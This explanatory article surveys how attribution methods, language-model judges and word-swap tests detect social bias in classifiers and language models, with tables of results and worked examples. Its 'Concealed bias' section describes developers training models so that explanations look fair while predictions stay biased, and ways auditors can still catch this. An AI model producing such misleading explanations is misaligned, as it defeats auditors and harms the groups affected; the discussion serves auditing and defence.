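| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
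| IG, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With the L2 norm, IG ranked fifth of the 15 variants that apply to BERT and sixth of the 15 that apply to Qwen3-4B. With the mean, it was useful on BERT but nearly useless on Qwen3-4B. The fairness correlation averages absolute values, so even an unrelated score comes out above zero. With 4,000 comments split evenly into four combinations of group and class, chance would give about 0.025, so a correlation of 0.04 is little evidence of a relationship.

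IG also used more memory than the methods that matched or beat it. On Qwen3-4B it needed 102 gigabytes, which required two high-end graphics cards, and took 1.8 seconds per comment. A plain gradient needed 20 gigabytes and took 0.24 seconds. Occlusion needed only 16 gigabytes but was slower than IG, at 4.2 seconds.

Occlusion and the L2 variants of the simpler gradient methods also did well on the other categories, the other models and Jigsaw. Their correlations were usually statistically significant in all, or all but one, of the combinations of group and class. Results were similar when Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B classified the sentiment of 1,000 tweets about men or women, and for two models that had not been trained to match human values. Correlations were lower mainly in models with little remaining unfairness, such as those trained on swapped copies of the comments.

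### Why the sign gets in the way

Wang and colleagues attribute the mean's weakness to its sign, since a signed score depends on getting the direction of each word's contribution right. The L2 norm avoids this problem because it has no sign.

The sign of the reliance score could distort the results in two ways. First, individual unfairness has no sign. Suppose three comments have reliance scores of −0.3, 0 and +0.3, and swapping the group changes the output by 20, 0 and 20 points. The correlation between reliance and unfairness is 0, although the size of the reliance predicts the unfairness perfectly. Second, positive and negative entries of an embedding can cancel when they are combined into the word's score.

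The occlusion results suggest that cancellation is the bigger problem. Occlusion gives each word a single signed number, so there are no entries to cancel. Removing the sign hardly changed its fairness correlation, which went from 0.62 to 0.66 on BERT and from 0.27 to 0.26 on Qwen3-4B. But for plain gradients on BERT, switching from the mean to the L2 norm raised the correlation from 0.06 to 0.50.

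The L2 version of IG detects bias better but loses completeness, which is the main reason to use IG. On BERT, the path from the baseline seems to improve the signed scores, since IG with the mean reached 0.45 and plain gradients with the mean reached only 0.06. This advantage disappeared on Qwen3-4B.

### Faithfulness did not predict success

Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions that better reflect a model's workings are also better at exposing its bias. They hid between 5% and 50% of each comment's words, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. They also measured how much of the probability remained when they kept only the highest-scoring words. Neither measure had a clear relationship with the fairness correlation.

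With IG, the mean looks more faithful than the L2 norm, but the L2 norm was better at finding biased predictions on both BERT and Qwen3-4B. On BERT, hiding the top words lowered the probability by an average of 10.7 points with the mean and 4.8 with the L2 norm. On Qwen3-4B, the drops were 14.2 and 12.3 points. The mismatch was greater for occlusion without signs, which had the best fairness correlation on BERT even though hiding its top words lowered the probability by only 0.8 points. That low figure is partly an artefact of ranking by absolute value, which mixes words that raise the probability with words that lower it.

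The two kinds of test also measure different things, since a faithfulness score depends on every word in the comment and sensitive token reliance depends only on the group words. Hiding "Muslim" is a different change from replacing it with "Christian". A model might treat both words as signs of toxicity, and then hiding either one would change its prediction a lot, even though swapping them would have no effect. The finding is therefore a reason not to choose a bias detector by its faithfulness score. It doesn't show that faithfulness is irrelevant, because it rests on two measures, both of which are computed on damaged text.

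### Reliance on the group word, or just an uncertain model?

Gradient scores may succeed partly because they reflect how undecided the model is, rather than the effect of the group word. When a model chooses between two answers, the gradient of a probability *p* equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. A word with the same effect on the logits therefore gets a gradient about 25 times larger when the model is undecided than when it is nearly certain.

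Individual unfairness behaves the same way, because a swap that shifts the logits slightly can move the probability by several points when the model is uncertain and by almost nothing when it is confident. If the attributions explain probabilities rather than logits, both the attribution scores and individual unfairness will be high for uncertain predictions and low for confident ones, so they will correlate even if the group word is equally influential in every comment. Wang and colleagues mention that dividing out the overall size of the scores made detection worse, as one would expect if some of the signal came from uncertainty.

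This would weaken the claim that a high score shows reliance on race, though the scores would still have some use, since undecided predictions are the ones that a swap can change. Comparing the group word's gradient with the gradients of ordinary words in the same comment, or with the model's confidence alone, would help separate the two explanations.

### Comparison with language-model judges

An easier way to look for bias is to ask a language model. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B judge its own 4,000 predictions on comments about race, and had GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, judge them too. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the answer. In another, they asked for the five words that had most influenced the answer, and counted the prediction as biased if the list included a group word. For comparison, they flagged the half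 of the predictions with the highest absolute reliance under the L2 norm of the plain gradient.

The last column of the table is the flagged predictions' share of all the unfairness, which follows from the counts and the averages.

| Judge | Flagged | Mean unfairness, flagged | Mean unfairness, not flagged | Fairness correlation | Share of unfairness flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | not computable | under 0.1% |
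| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 0.104 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 0.051 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 0.092 | 70% |
| Plain gradient, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 0.194 | 98% |

When judging its own answers, Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, all of them "toxic" verdicts, and these were far less unfair on average than the ones it didn't flag. GPT-OSS-120B's flags were more accurate, but it missed most of the unfairness. Asking for ten words instead of five made both judges slightly worse.

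The comparison somewhat favors the gradient method, which had access to the model's weights. It also flagged five times as many predictions as GPT-OSS-120B did with its yes-or-no answers, which makes it easier to catch more of the unfairness. But gradients still separated the predictions much better when the number of flags was similar, as with the lists of five words. Both judges are models from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do.

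The gradient score has by far the best correlation in the table, but it is only 0.194. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which here is less than 4%. The correlation is low partly because the score was reduced to a yes-or-no flag. The full score reaches 0.32, which still accounts for only about 10% of the variation.

A weak correlation and a gap between averages of 5.02 and 0.09 can both occur if unfairness is very unevenly spread. If the correlation across all 4,000 predictions is close to 0.194, these averages imply a standard deviation of about 13 points around a mean of 2.6. Most predictions must then barely change when the group is swapped, while a few change by tens of points. So nearly all of the unfair predictions are in the flagged half, but most predictions in that half may be fair.

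A low score on a single comment is therefore fairly good evidence that the prediction is unbiased, but a high score is only weak evidence of bias. An auditor could set aside the lowest-scoring half of the predictions and test the rest by swapping the group words.

### When a swap would do instead

With two groups, running the model once more on the comment with its group words swapped gives the individual unfairness directly. No attribution method is more accurate than that, and IG needs dozens of runs. Attributions are more useful for detecting bias when a swapped text is hard to write or nobody knows which words to swap.

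Biased predictions can be detected well even with an incomplete word list. In one experiment on gender, Wang and colleagues computed reliance only from pronouns such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness by swapping a full list of 222 words for each gender. Detection was almost as good as when reliance was computed from the full list, presumably because the pronouns and the other gendered words often occur in the same comments.

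Word attributions can pick out gender clues that a list of sensitive words would miss. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes classifiers that guess an applicant's gender from letters without explicit gender words. The study used SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, to find the words behind these guesses. To reduce noise, it averaged each word's score over many letters and kept only words that occurred at least 20 times. But the scores explain guesses about gender, so a further test would have to show whether the same words affect decisions about applicants.

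### Can people spot bias from attributions?

In practice, a person will often read the attributions. Wang and colleagues ran a small study in which six people looked at 48 comments about race that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly. For each comment, the participants saw attributions from three methods and rated, from 1 to 5, how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. They also rated how easy each explanation was to interpret. IG was not one of the study's six methods.

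| Method | Correlation of perceived bias with unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign removed | 0.433 | 2.92 |
| Attention | 0.402 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.342 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.254 | 2.52 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.123 | 3.18 |
| Gradient × input, mean | −0.078 | 2.44 |

People found explanations from gradient × input with the L2 norm easiest to interpret, but these were among the least helpful for spotting bias. This fits the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, since an explanation can be clear without being informative. Four of the six participants said that explanations without signs helped them more because they were less noisy. But with only 48 comments, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

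### Ranking models by fairness

A company with several candidate models may want to know which is fairest. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each encoder model (the ordinary one and six with different fairness techniques) and four prompts for each decoder model. They ranked the options in each set by average absolute reliance on 200 to 500 validation comments, then checked the ranking against average individual unfairness on a separate test set.

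The baseline ranked the versions by individual unfairness measured directly on the validation comments. Some attribution methods matched the true ranking well in particular cases, such as the L2 norm of the plain gradient for race and religion on BERT, but none matched the baseline consistently. For the decoder models, the baseline put all the versions in the right order, a rank correlation of 1. A perfect ranking is easier to get with only four versions, but attributions still could not improve on it. Direct measurement was also best at picking the fairest version, and it usually takes less computation.

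Attributions can work within one model, where every comment is scored on the same scale, but fail when comparing models, because the fairness techniques can change the size of a model's attributions. If one version's attributions are generally twice as large as another's, its group words will get higher scores even if its answers are no less fair.

Group disparity was harder to predict. Neither the attributions nor the disparities measured on the validation comments ranked the versions better than chance. A few hundred comments may be too few, since each group's error rate depends only on the comments the model gets wrong.

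### Using attributions as a training penalty

Attributions can also help change a model. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues addressed classifiers that treated words such as "gay" or "black" as signs of hate speech wherever they occurred. They added an explanation-based penalty to BERT's training so that it would also learn from the context around these words.

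Wang and colleagues used the same idea with a range of attribution methods. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its task loss, a number that measures its errors. They added a second term:

total loss = task loss + α × average attribution of the sensitive tokens

The attribution term measures the size of the attributions, regardless of their direction. The number α controls how strongly training pushes these attributions towards zero. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model may ignore useful information. The researchers tried several values for each method and chose the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation data.

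Across methods, the penalty consistently reduced the disparity in false negatives, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Attention and gradient × input with the L2 norm gave the most reliable results. IG required so much computation during training that Wang and colleagues tried it only on BERT and only for race. The table compares two versions of the IG penalty with an ordinary BERT model, and lower numbers are better throughout. The L1 version sums the absolute values of an embedding's scores.

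| Measure of bias | Ordinary BERT | IG penalty, L1 | IG penalty, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| Disparity in false negatives | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Disparity in false positives | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Disparity in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |

Accuracy fell from 79.0% to between 77.7% and 78.6%. The penalty cut the disparity in false negatives by more than half and reduced individual unfairness by about a fifth, but increased the other two disparities. The values 3.34 and 3.42 each appear twice, which may be a copying error. The rows use different values of α, each chosen to suit the measure in that row, so one model may not achieve all the improvements.

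Training on swapped copies reduced individual unfairness much further, but increased the disparity in false negatives. Combining such techniques with a penalty looks promising. Swapped copies with a gradient × input penalty (L2) reduced individual unfairness for race to 0.21, compared with 0.55 for swapped copies alone and 2.76 for the penalty alone. Some combinations with the L1 penalty scored 0.01 or less. Those scores need checking, because a classifier that gave every comment the same answer would also score zero, and Wang and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the combinations.

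### Detection after the penalty

A penalty on attributions might make a model's attributions look less biased while its predictions stay biased. Earlier research had shown that developers can train models to hide bias in this way. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on BERT models they had trained with penalties to reduce racial bias.

Occlusion and the L2 variants of plain gradients, gradient × input and DeepLIFT still identified the biased predictions about as well as before. IG's fairness correlation fell when the penalty was based on gradients, and its L2 version was the only L2 variant that stopped being reliable. Attention scores also dropped sharply, especially after a penalty on attention.

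It is unclear why IG should be more fragile than the plain gradient. An auditor should not rely on IG alone to check a model whose developers may have trained it with a gradient penalty. Occlusion is safer because it measures how the output changes when a word is removed, and training cannot easily hide that change without also making the model less dependent on the word.

### Position can look like bias

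The word "bias" has another meaning in research on attributions. Datta and colleagues studied prompts with worked examples (in-context learning) and found that later examples had higher IG scores, which they called a positional bias. Methods that don't use gradients had shown the same pattern, which suggests that the models do give later examples more weight.

This bias concerns where an example stands in the prompt, not whom it mentions, so it is not social bias. Auditors could easily confuse the two. Suppose a prompt contains several past hiring decisions and the last one concerns a woman. A high score for that example may reflect only its place in the prompt. Reordering the examples and recomputing the scores would show whether the high score stays with the woman or with the last position.

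*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports less success with IG on such prompts. In each of its prompts, one example settles what the rule is. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. An example in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. A good attribution method should give this example one of the two highest scores.

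On five such tasks, and on a simpler one that only required looking up a value given earlier in the prompt, IG was the least accurate of the gradient methods, and the plain gradient's norm was usually the most accurate. Ye and colleagues suspect that IG's path caused the problem, because a prompt halfway between the baseline and the real input may no longer pose the same task. The comparison also put IG at a disadvantage, because the other methods explained why the model chose the right answer over the wrong one, while IG explained only the right answer. Ignoring signs, as the gradient norm does, had also helped in detecting social bias.

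An attribution method can itself be biased towards certain positions or symbols. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One data set contained only full stops and commas. There was nothing to learn, so the highest attribution should have fallen on every position and every symbol about equally often. On ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the sequence. IG spread its top scores more evenly over the positions, but gave them to full stops more often than to commas.

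The pattern persisted over ten training runs with different random starting points, and Kamp and colleagues calculated that chance could not explain it. Some of the pattern may come from the models rather than the attribution methods, but the methods disagreed even on the same model. If IG can give a full stop a higher attribution than a comma for no good reason, it might do the same with two names. A difference between the average attributions of two groups' names is therefore weak evidence of bias unless swapping the names confirms the bias.

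### Larger models

The largest model that Wang and colleagues tested for bias has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Leading commercial models are far larger, and it is not clear whether anyone has repeated the study on one that size. One obstacle is that IG needs too much memory on large models. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations, includes IG for encoder models but omits it for language models with 7 billion parameters or more for this reason.

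Gradient methods may also be less accurate on larger models. Ye and colleagues tested models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and found that these methods tended to get worse as the models grew. Asking the model which example had mattered most worked better on larger models, at least on some tasks. Their tasks did not involve social groups, so the trend may not carry over to bias. But in Wang and colleagues' results, the best fairness correlation for race fell from 0.66 on BERT, which has 110 million parameters, to 0.32 on Qwen3-4B. Those two models also differ in design and training, so we can't conclude that size alone caused the drop.

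## When attributions mislead about bias

A correctly computed attribution can still lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion about bias. The auditor may treat the score as a prediction of how the model would respond to a changed input, or treat a low score for a group word as proof of fairness. A biased model may still give the group word a low score because other words signal the group without naming it, or because developers trained the model to produce harmless-looking scores.

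### The impossibility theorems

Consider a model with a single input and the output

F(x) = 4x(1 − x)

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its gradient is 4 − 8x. With a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1, integrated gradients (IG) gives

IG = (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ (4 − 8α) dα = 4 − 4 = 0

But the slope at x = 1 is −4, and lowering x from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36. So x affects the output even though its attribution is 0.

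Using more integration steps or another method that satisfies completeness would not help. With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal F(1) − F(0), which is 0 for F(x) = 4x(1 − x). The attribution is also 0 for −4x(1 − x), whose slope at x = 1 is +4 rather than −4, and for a model that always outputs 0. The three models therefore get the same attribution even though they respond differently to a small change in x.

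Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP both qualify.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the real input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks built from ReLUs can do this.
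- The baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

Suppose the user has only the attributions and wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one input increases. The theorem covers every rule for turning attributions into an answer, including rules that involve chance. Specificity is the rule's probability of being right about the rising model on which it does worst, and sensitivity is the same for the falling models. The theorem states that

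specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.5, and a rule that always answers "rising" scores 1 + 0. No rule based on the attributions can beat that total of 1, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean when they call attributions no better than random guessing.

The proof uses the fact that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. A rising model and a falling one can therefore have the same attribution, as 4x(1 − x) and its mirror image do. A rule that uses only the attribution to decide whether a model is rising or falling must treat the two alike, so if it is right about one with probability *p*, it is right about the other with probability 1 − *p*.

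The result applies to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, such as working out whether a rejected loan applicant should raise or lower some figure. The other is finding spurious features, inputs that should not affect the output but do, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Checking whether a hiring score depends on the candidate's race is an example of the second use. The plain gradient is reliable for both uses when the changes to the input are small enough. IG may not be, because its attributions also depend on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baseline.

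The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not contradict the correlation of 0.57 that Wang and colleagues found between IG scores and individual unfairness on BERT. Every rule fails on some possible model, but training may seldom produce such a model. The correlation also came from the L2 version of IG, which the theorem does not cover because it is not complete. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee, so a method that works on BERT may still fail on another model.

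To test how often IG fails on trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables (such as credit approvals) and three of images. They measured the effect of varying one feature at a time, then checked whether the attributions predicted it. IG and SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and similar local methods did much better on some of the tables but not on the images. None of the data was text, and most of the changes were small, whereas swapping a word replaces its whole embedding.

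Bilodeau and colleagues also state an average-case result for curves of the form axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. They calculate that at x = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. This is true if the baselines average to zero, but not for every baseline their conditions allow. With n = 2 and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, the signs differ about 31% of the time. With 0.8 as the only baseline, they differ about 2% of the time, because that baseline is close to the real input.

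Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then answer it by running the model on many changed inputs. For one feature, the chance of detecting a spurious effect with n runs is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time and never give a false positive. Testing ten features that may matter in combination takes roughly 20,000 runs.

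Questions about bias usually take less work to answer, because the auditor cares about a few specific swaps instead of a continuous range of values. Running the model on both members of a counterfactual pair will expose a misleading attribution. The theorem also stops applying when the counterfactual text is the baseline, because the baseline then represents the change the auditor is asking about.

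However, a swap is conclusive only for the text the auditor changed. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked how much one explanation narrows down what a model could be. They call an explanation informative if the models that fit it form a simpler set than the models that fit the prediction alone. If the model could be any differentiable function, neither a gradient explanation nor a counterfactual explanation (a changed input that gets a different decision) is informative.

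Both kinds of explanation become informative if the user also knows that the model is smooth enough, or if the developer can vouch that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input. The proofs cover tabular data and plain gradients, though Günther and colleagues expect many of them to carry over to methods derived from the gradient. They doubt that such explanations, in their current form, are appropriate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation. An auditor therefore can't rely on a single swap and has to test many texts like those the model will process.

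### Importance is not unfairness

Even an accurate attribution does not show whether the model's behaviour is fair. Khalidi and Clemen, in *A Fairness Analysis of GPT-2’s Interpretability with GNN-Generated Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, argue that a low weight on group membership does not guarantee group fairness, and that using membership can sometimes help achieve it.

Suppose an employer wants people with a skill level of at least 10, and men and women are equally skilled on average. The applications list years of continuous employment. For men this number equals their skill level, but for women it is 2 lower because of career breaks that did not affect their skill. One model uses only the recorded years as its score. Another adds 2 to the recorded years if the candidate is a woman.

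| Candidate | Skill | Recorded years | Score without sex | Score with sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Woman | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

In the model that ignores sex, the attribution of sex is 0, yet the model rejects all women with skill between 10 and 12, who are qualified, and accepts every qualified man. In the model that uses sex, the woman's sex has an attribution of 2 (with a man as the baseline), and the model makes no mistakes about either group. An auditor who chose the model with the lower attribution for sex would therefore choose the one that rejects qualified women.

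A swap test would also make the wrong model look fairer. Changing only the candidate's sex changes the accurate model's score by 2 and the other model's score by 0, so the accurate model has more individual unfairness, though less group disparity. This comparison does not settle whether an employer may lawfully adjust scores in this way.

Sex has no statistical link to skill in this example. The accurate model uses it only to correct a distortion in the recorded years. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that IG, SHAP, plain gradients and several other methods give non-zero importance to suppressor variables. The attribution of 2 is therefore not evidence that women in the data are more skilled than men.

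Khalidi and Clemen's experiment adds less than their argument. They combined GPT-2 with a graph neural network, which represents each item in a graph by numbers computed from its neighbours, and trained the combined model to predict whether a user had rated a film. The data contained 32 million ratings, most for a small share of the films, so the groups in question were heavily rated and little-rated films, not groups of people.

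The internal representations of the two kinds of film formed clearly separate clusters in the combined model but not in GPT-2 alone. Khalidi and Clemen interpret this as a sign that the combined model processes the imbalance systematically, and suggest that developers could use the separation to promote neglected films. But they did not measure whether the recommendations were fair, and the clusters do not prove that the model uses the distinction in its predictions.

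An auditor can test for this problem by comparing error rates between groups on cases where the right answer is known. In the hiring example, they would compare the shares of skilled men and skilled women that each model rejects. This requires a lot of labelled data, since even direct measurements on a few hundred comments failed to predict group disparity in the toxicity experiments.

### Proxies

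Sensitive token reliance covers only the words on a list. A proxy is some other feature that carries information about the group, such as a first name, a dialect or a college. Suppose a model scores applications by

score = 0.5 + 0.3d − 0.2c + 0g

Here d is 1 if the applicant has a relevant degree, c is 1 if the application names a women's college, and g is 1 if it contains the word "she". For a woman whose application has all three features, the score is 0.6. IG attributes 0.3 to the degree, −0.2 to the college and 0 to "she" when the baseline is an empty application.

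If the list of sensitive tokens contains only pronouns, sensitive token reliance is 0. Replacing "she" with "he" doesn't change the score, so the measured individual unfairness is also 0. But if half of the female applicants and none of the male applicants went to a women's college, women will score 0.1 lower on average than equally qualified men. The IG attributions do include the college's effect, but sensitive token reliance misses it because it counts only the pronouns.

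The same thing happens with real text. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation, out of 28, from the biography without its first sentence. They then deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr", and retrained the classifiers. For each occupation, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men that the classifier recognised correctly.

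Deleting the gender words reduced the gaps without hurting overall accuracy, but substantial gaps remained. The classifiers still tended to do better on women in occupations with many women and worse in occupations with few. Across three types of classifier, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in the occupation was 0.82 to 0.86 before the deletion and 0.71 to 0.74 after it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their sex.

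Such gaps can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose that 20% of surgeons are women, and a classifier recognises 60% of the female surgeons and 75% of the male ones. Women then make up only 17% of the surgeons it recognises. A recruiter who relied on the classifier would see a smaller share of women than the field actually has.

IG can help to find proxies if the auditor looks at every word. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic job applications that contain real biographies and scores deliberately lowered for women. IG measures how much each word matters to a model trained on these scores. The developer removes influential words that seem irrelevant to the job or that correlate with gender, then retrains the model and repeats the process. The paper reports that its framework, which also includes a way to remove gender information inside the network,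 kept the models from reproducing the bias. Someone still has to judge which words are proxies and which are legitimate evidence.

That is harder when the signal is spread over a whole text. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-4, on tweets in African American English and standard American English. One part of the study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation that had the same meaning. The prompts never mentioned race.

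When the models judged a defendant's guilt from a single text alone, they convicted in 68.7% of cases if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Yet when the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described them in entirely positive terms. A test that swapped only group names would have missed the prejudice.

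Word attributions are poorly suited to detecting bias triggered by dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that each of eight features of African American English triggered stereotypes by itself. One of these features is leaving out "is" or "are", and a missing word has no token to receive an attribution. Rewriting the whole text in another dialect while keeping its meaning, as they did, exposes the bias. The problem persists in more recent models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports more negative associations with African American English in nine of ten models when they described a speaker as a neighbour, and in all ten when they described a speaker as a roommate.

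Weak clues can also add up to a strong signal. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless applications for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 versions that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies they listed. When Gemini 3 Flash guessed the applicant's gender from the languages alone, its F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.47. The score rose to 0.77 after activities were added, 0.86 after volunteering and 0.98 after hobbies. Each clue may have a small attribution even if the clues together identify the group, and sensitive token reliance would record only the largest attribution.

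The clues also affected the outcomes. Across 18 models, applications with markers of Chinese or white men tended to do best, and those with markers of Malay or Indian women were often near the bottom. When each model compared the applications with an unmarked version, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Listing robotics or chess may indicate a candidate's skills as well as their sex. But when applications differed only in the stated language, which no job required, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models that Tan and colleagues tested this way.

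A model may be able to infer a person's group without using that inference. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained recoverable from German applications written by language models, even after anonymisation. This creates a risk of bias in later decisions but does not show that those decisions are biased. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups and found little or no bias on average when the models matched candidates against a clear job description. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that recent models have become less biased about explicit race and gender, but that bias related to educational background persists.

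Educational background is hard to interpret because a college can signal prestige or location as well as race. Karvonen and Marks added college alumni network memberships to anonymous applications. They compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and of broadly similar standing. Several open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

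To check whether race was responsible, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of texts to find the direction in which the network's internal numbers differ between Black and white people. They then moved the numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The preference for the historically Black colleges shrank considerably, which suggests that much of it came from race rather than prestige.

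An auditor who suspects a proxy can change it, keep the qualifications the same and see whether the decision changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automated the search for proxies that nobody suspects. A language model proposes features that might matter, the system creates versions of the input with and without each feature, and a statistical test identifies the features that change the decision. On seven models, the method rediscovered known biases about gender and race and found others related to Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. Any such search can miss proxies, so the auditor should also compare outcomes between real groups when group membership is known.

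### Concealed bias

In 2020, Dimanov et al., Slack et al., and Pruthi et al. warned that an explanation can make a biased model look fair, and some of them showed that developers can train a model to produce such explanations. A low attribution for a group word is therefore weak evidence of fairness when the developer had a reason to want it low.

Occlusion and most L2 methods still worked on the models that Wang and colleagues had trained to have low attributions, but IG did not. Dimanov and colleagues had been more pessimistic, and Wang and colleagues think this is because the earlier study looked only at the size of the attributions, not at how they relate to unfairness.

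Suppose three comments have reliance scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and training divides them all by 100 without changing how unfair the predictions are. An auditor who flags every score above 0.05 would now flag none of them, even though the scores still rank the comments in the same order and have the same correlation with unfairness. Comparing comments within one model is therefore safer than applying a fixed threshold.

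Wang and colleagues were trying to make their models fairer, but a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could also train against occlusion. These results therefore do not show that occlusion would detect bias that a developer had deliberately hidden. The stronger test is to compare the model's decisions on swapped texts that the auditor has chosen and the developer has not seen.

Even a swap test can miss bias if the prompts are too simple. Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate and gave them applications that differed only in signals of race or gender. With a basic prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points in four open models. When the researchers added a company's name, location and culture to the prompt, the gap in one of them, Mistral Small 24B, rose to 11 points.

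When Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o were given the same kind of company information and answered only yes or no, they developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first. They returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although this test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule. Karvonen and Marks had not trained any of these models to hide bias. An employer should therefore run the swaps with the prompts, job descriptions and selection rules it uses.

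## Tracing bias to single neurons

Word attributions and swap tests link a biased answer to words in the prompt, but they don't show which parts of the network turn those words into the answer. If a few neurons were responsible, developers could reduce the bias by switching them off, without retraining the model. *The Devil Is in the Neurons* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces integrated gap gradients (IG²), an adaptation of integrated gradients (IG) for finding such neurons. Switching off the neurons IG² finds lowers bias scores, but in some models it also damages unrelated abilities.

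Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In most of this research, a neuron is a unit of the feed-forward part. It computes one number, its activation, from the numbers that represent a token, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the token's representation. A neuron with an activation of 0 adds nothing. The base version of BERT has 36,864 neurons, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 458,000.

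### How IG² scores a neuron

IG² starts with a fill-in prompt such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___". Liu and colleagues built 193,800 of these prompts by combining 17 templates, 600 adjectives (half flattering, half unflattering), and 19 pairs of groups, such as female and male or Muslim and Catholic. None of the prompts contains evidence about the person's group.

For each prompt, the paper measures the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities of being the answer. If the model gives "female" 0.40 and "male" 0.10, the gap is 0.30. The paper calls this the "logits gap", but its formula uses probabilities, which can behave differently from logits. If a change to the network lowers the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.01, the probability gap shrinks by 90%, but "female" is still four times as likely as "male", so the difference between their logits is unchanged. A neuron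 that makes the model more likely to answer with any gender word can therefore get a high score without affecting which gender is more likely.

The score of a neuron with activation w̄ is

IG²(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂ |P(d₁ | αw̄) − P(d₂ | αw̄)| / ∂w] dα

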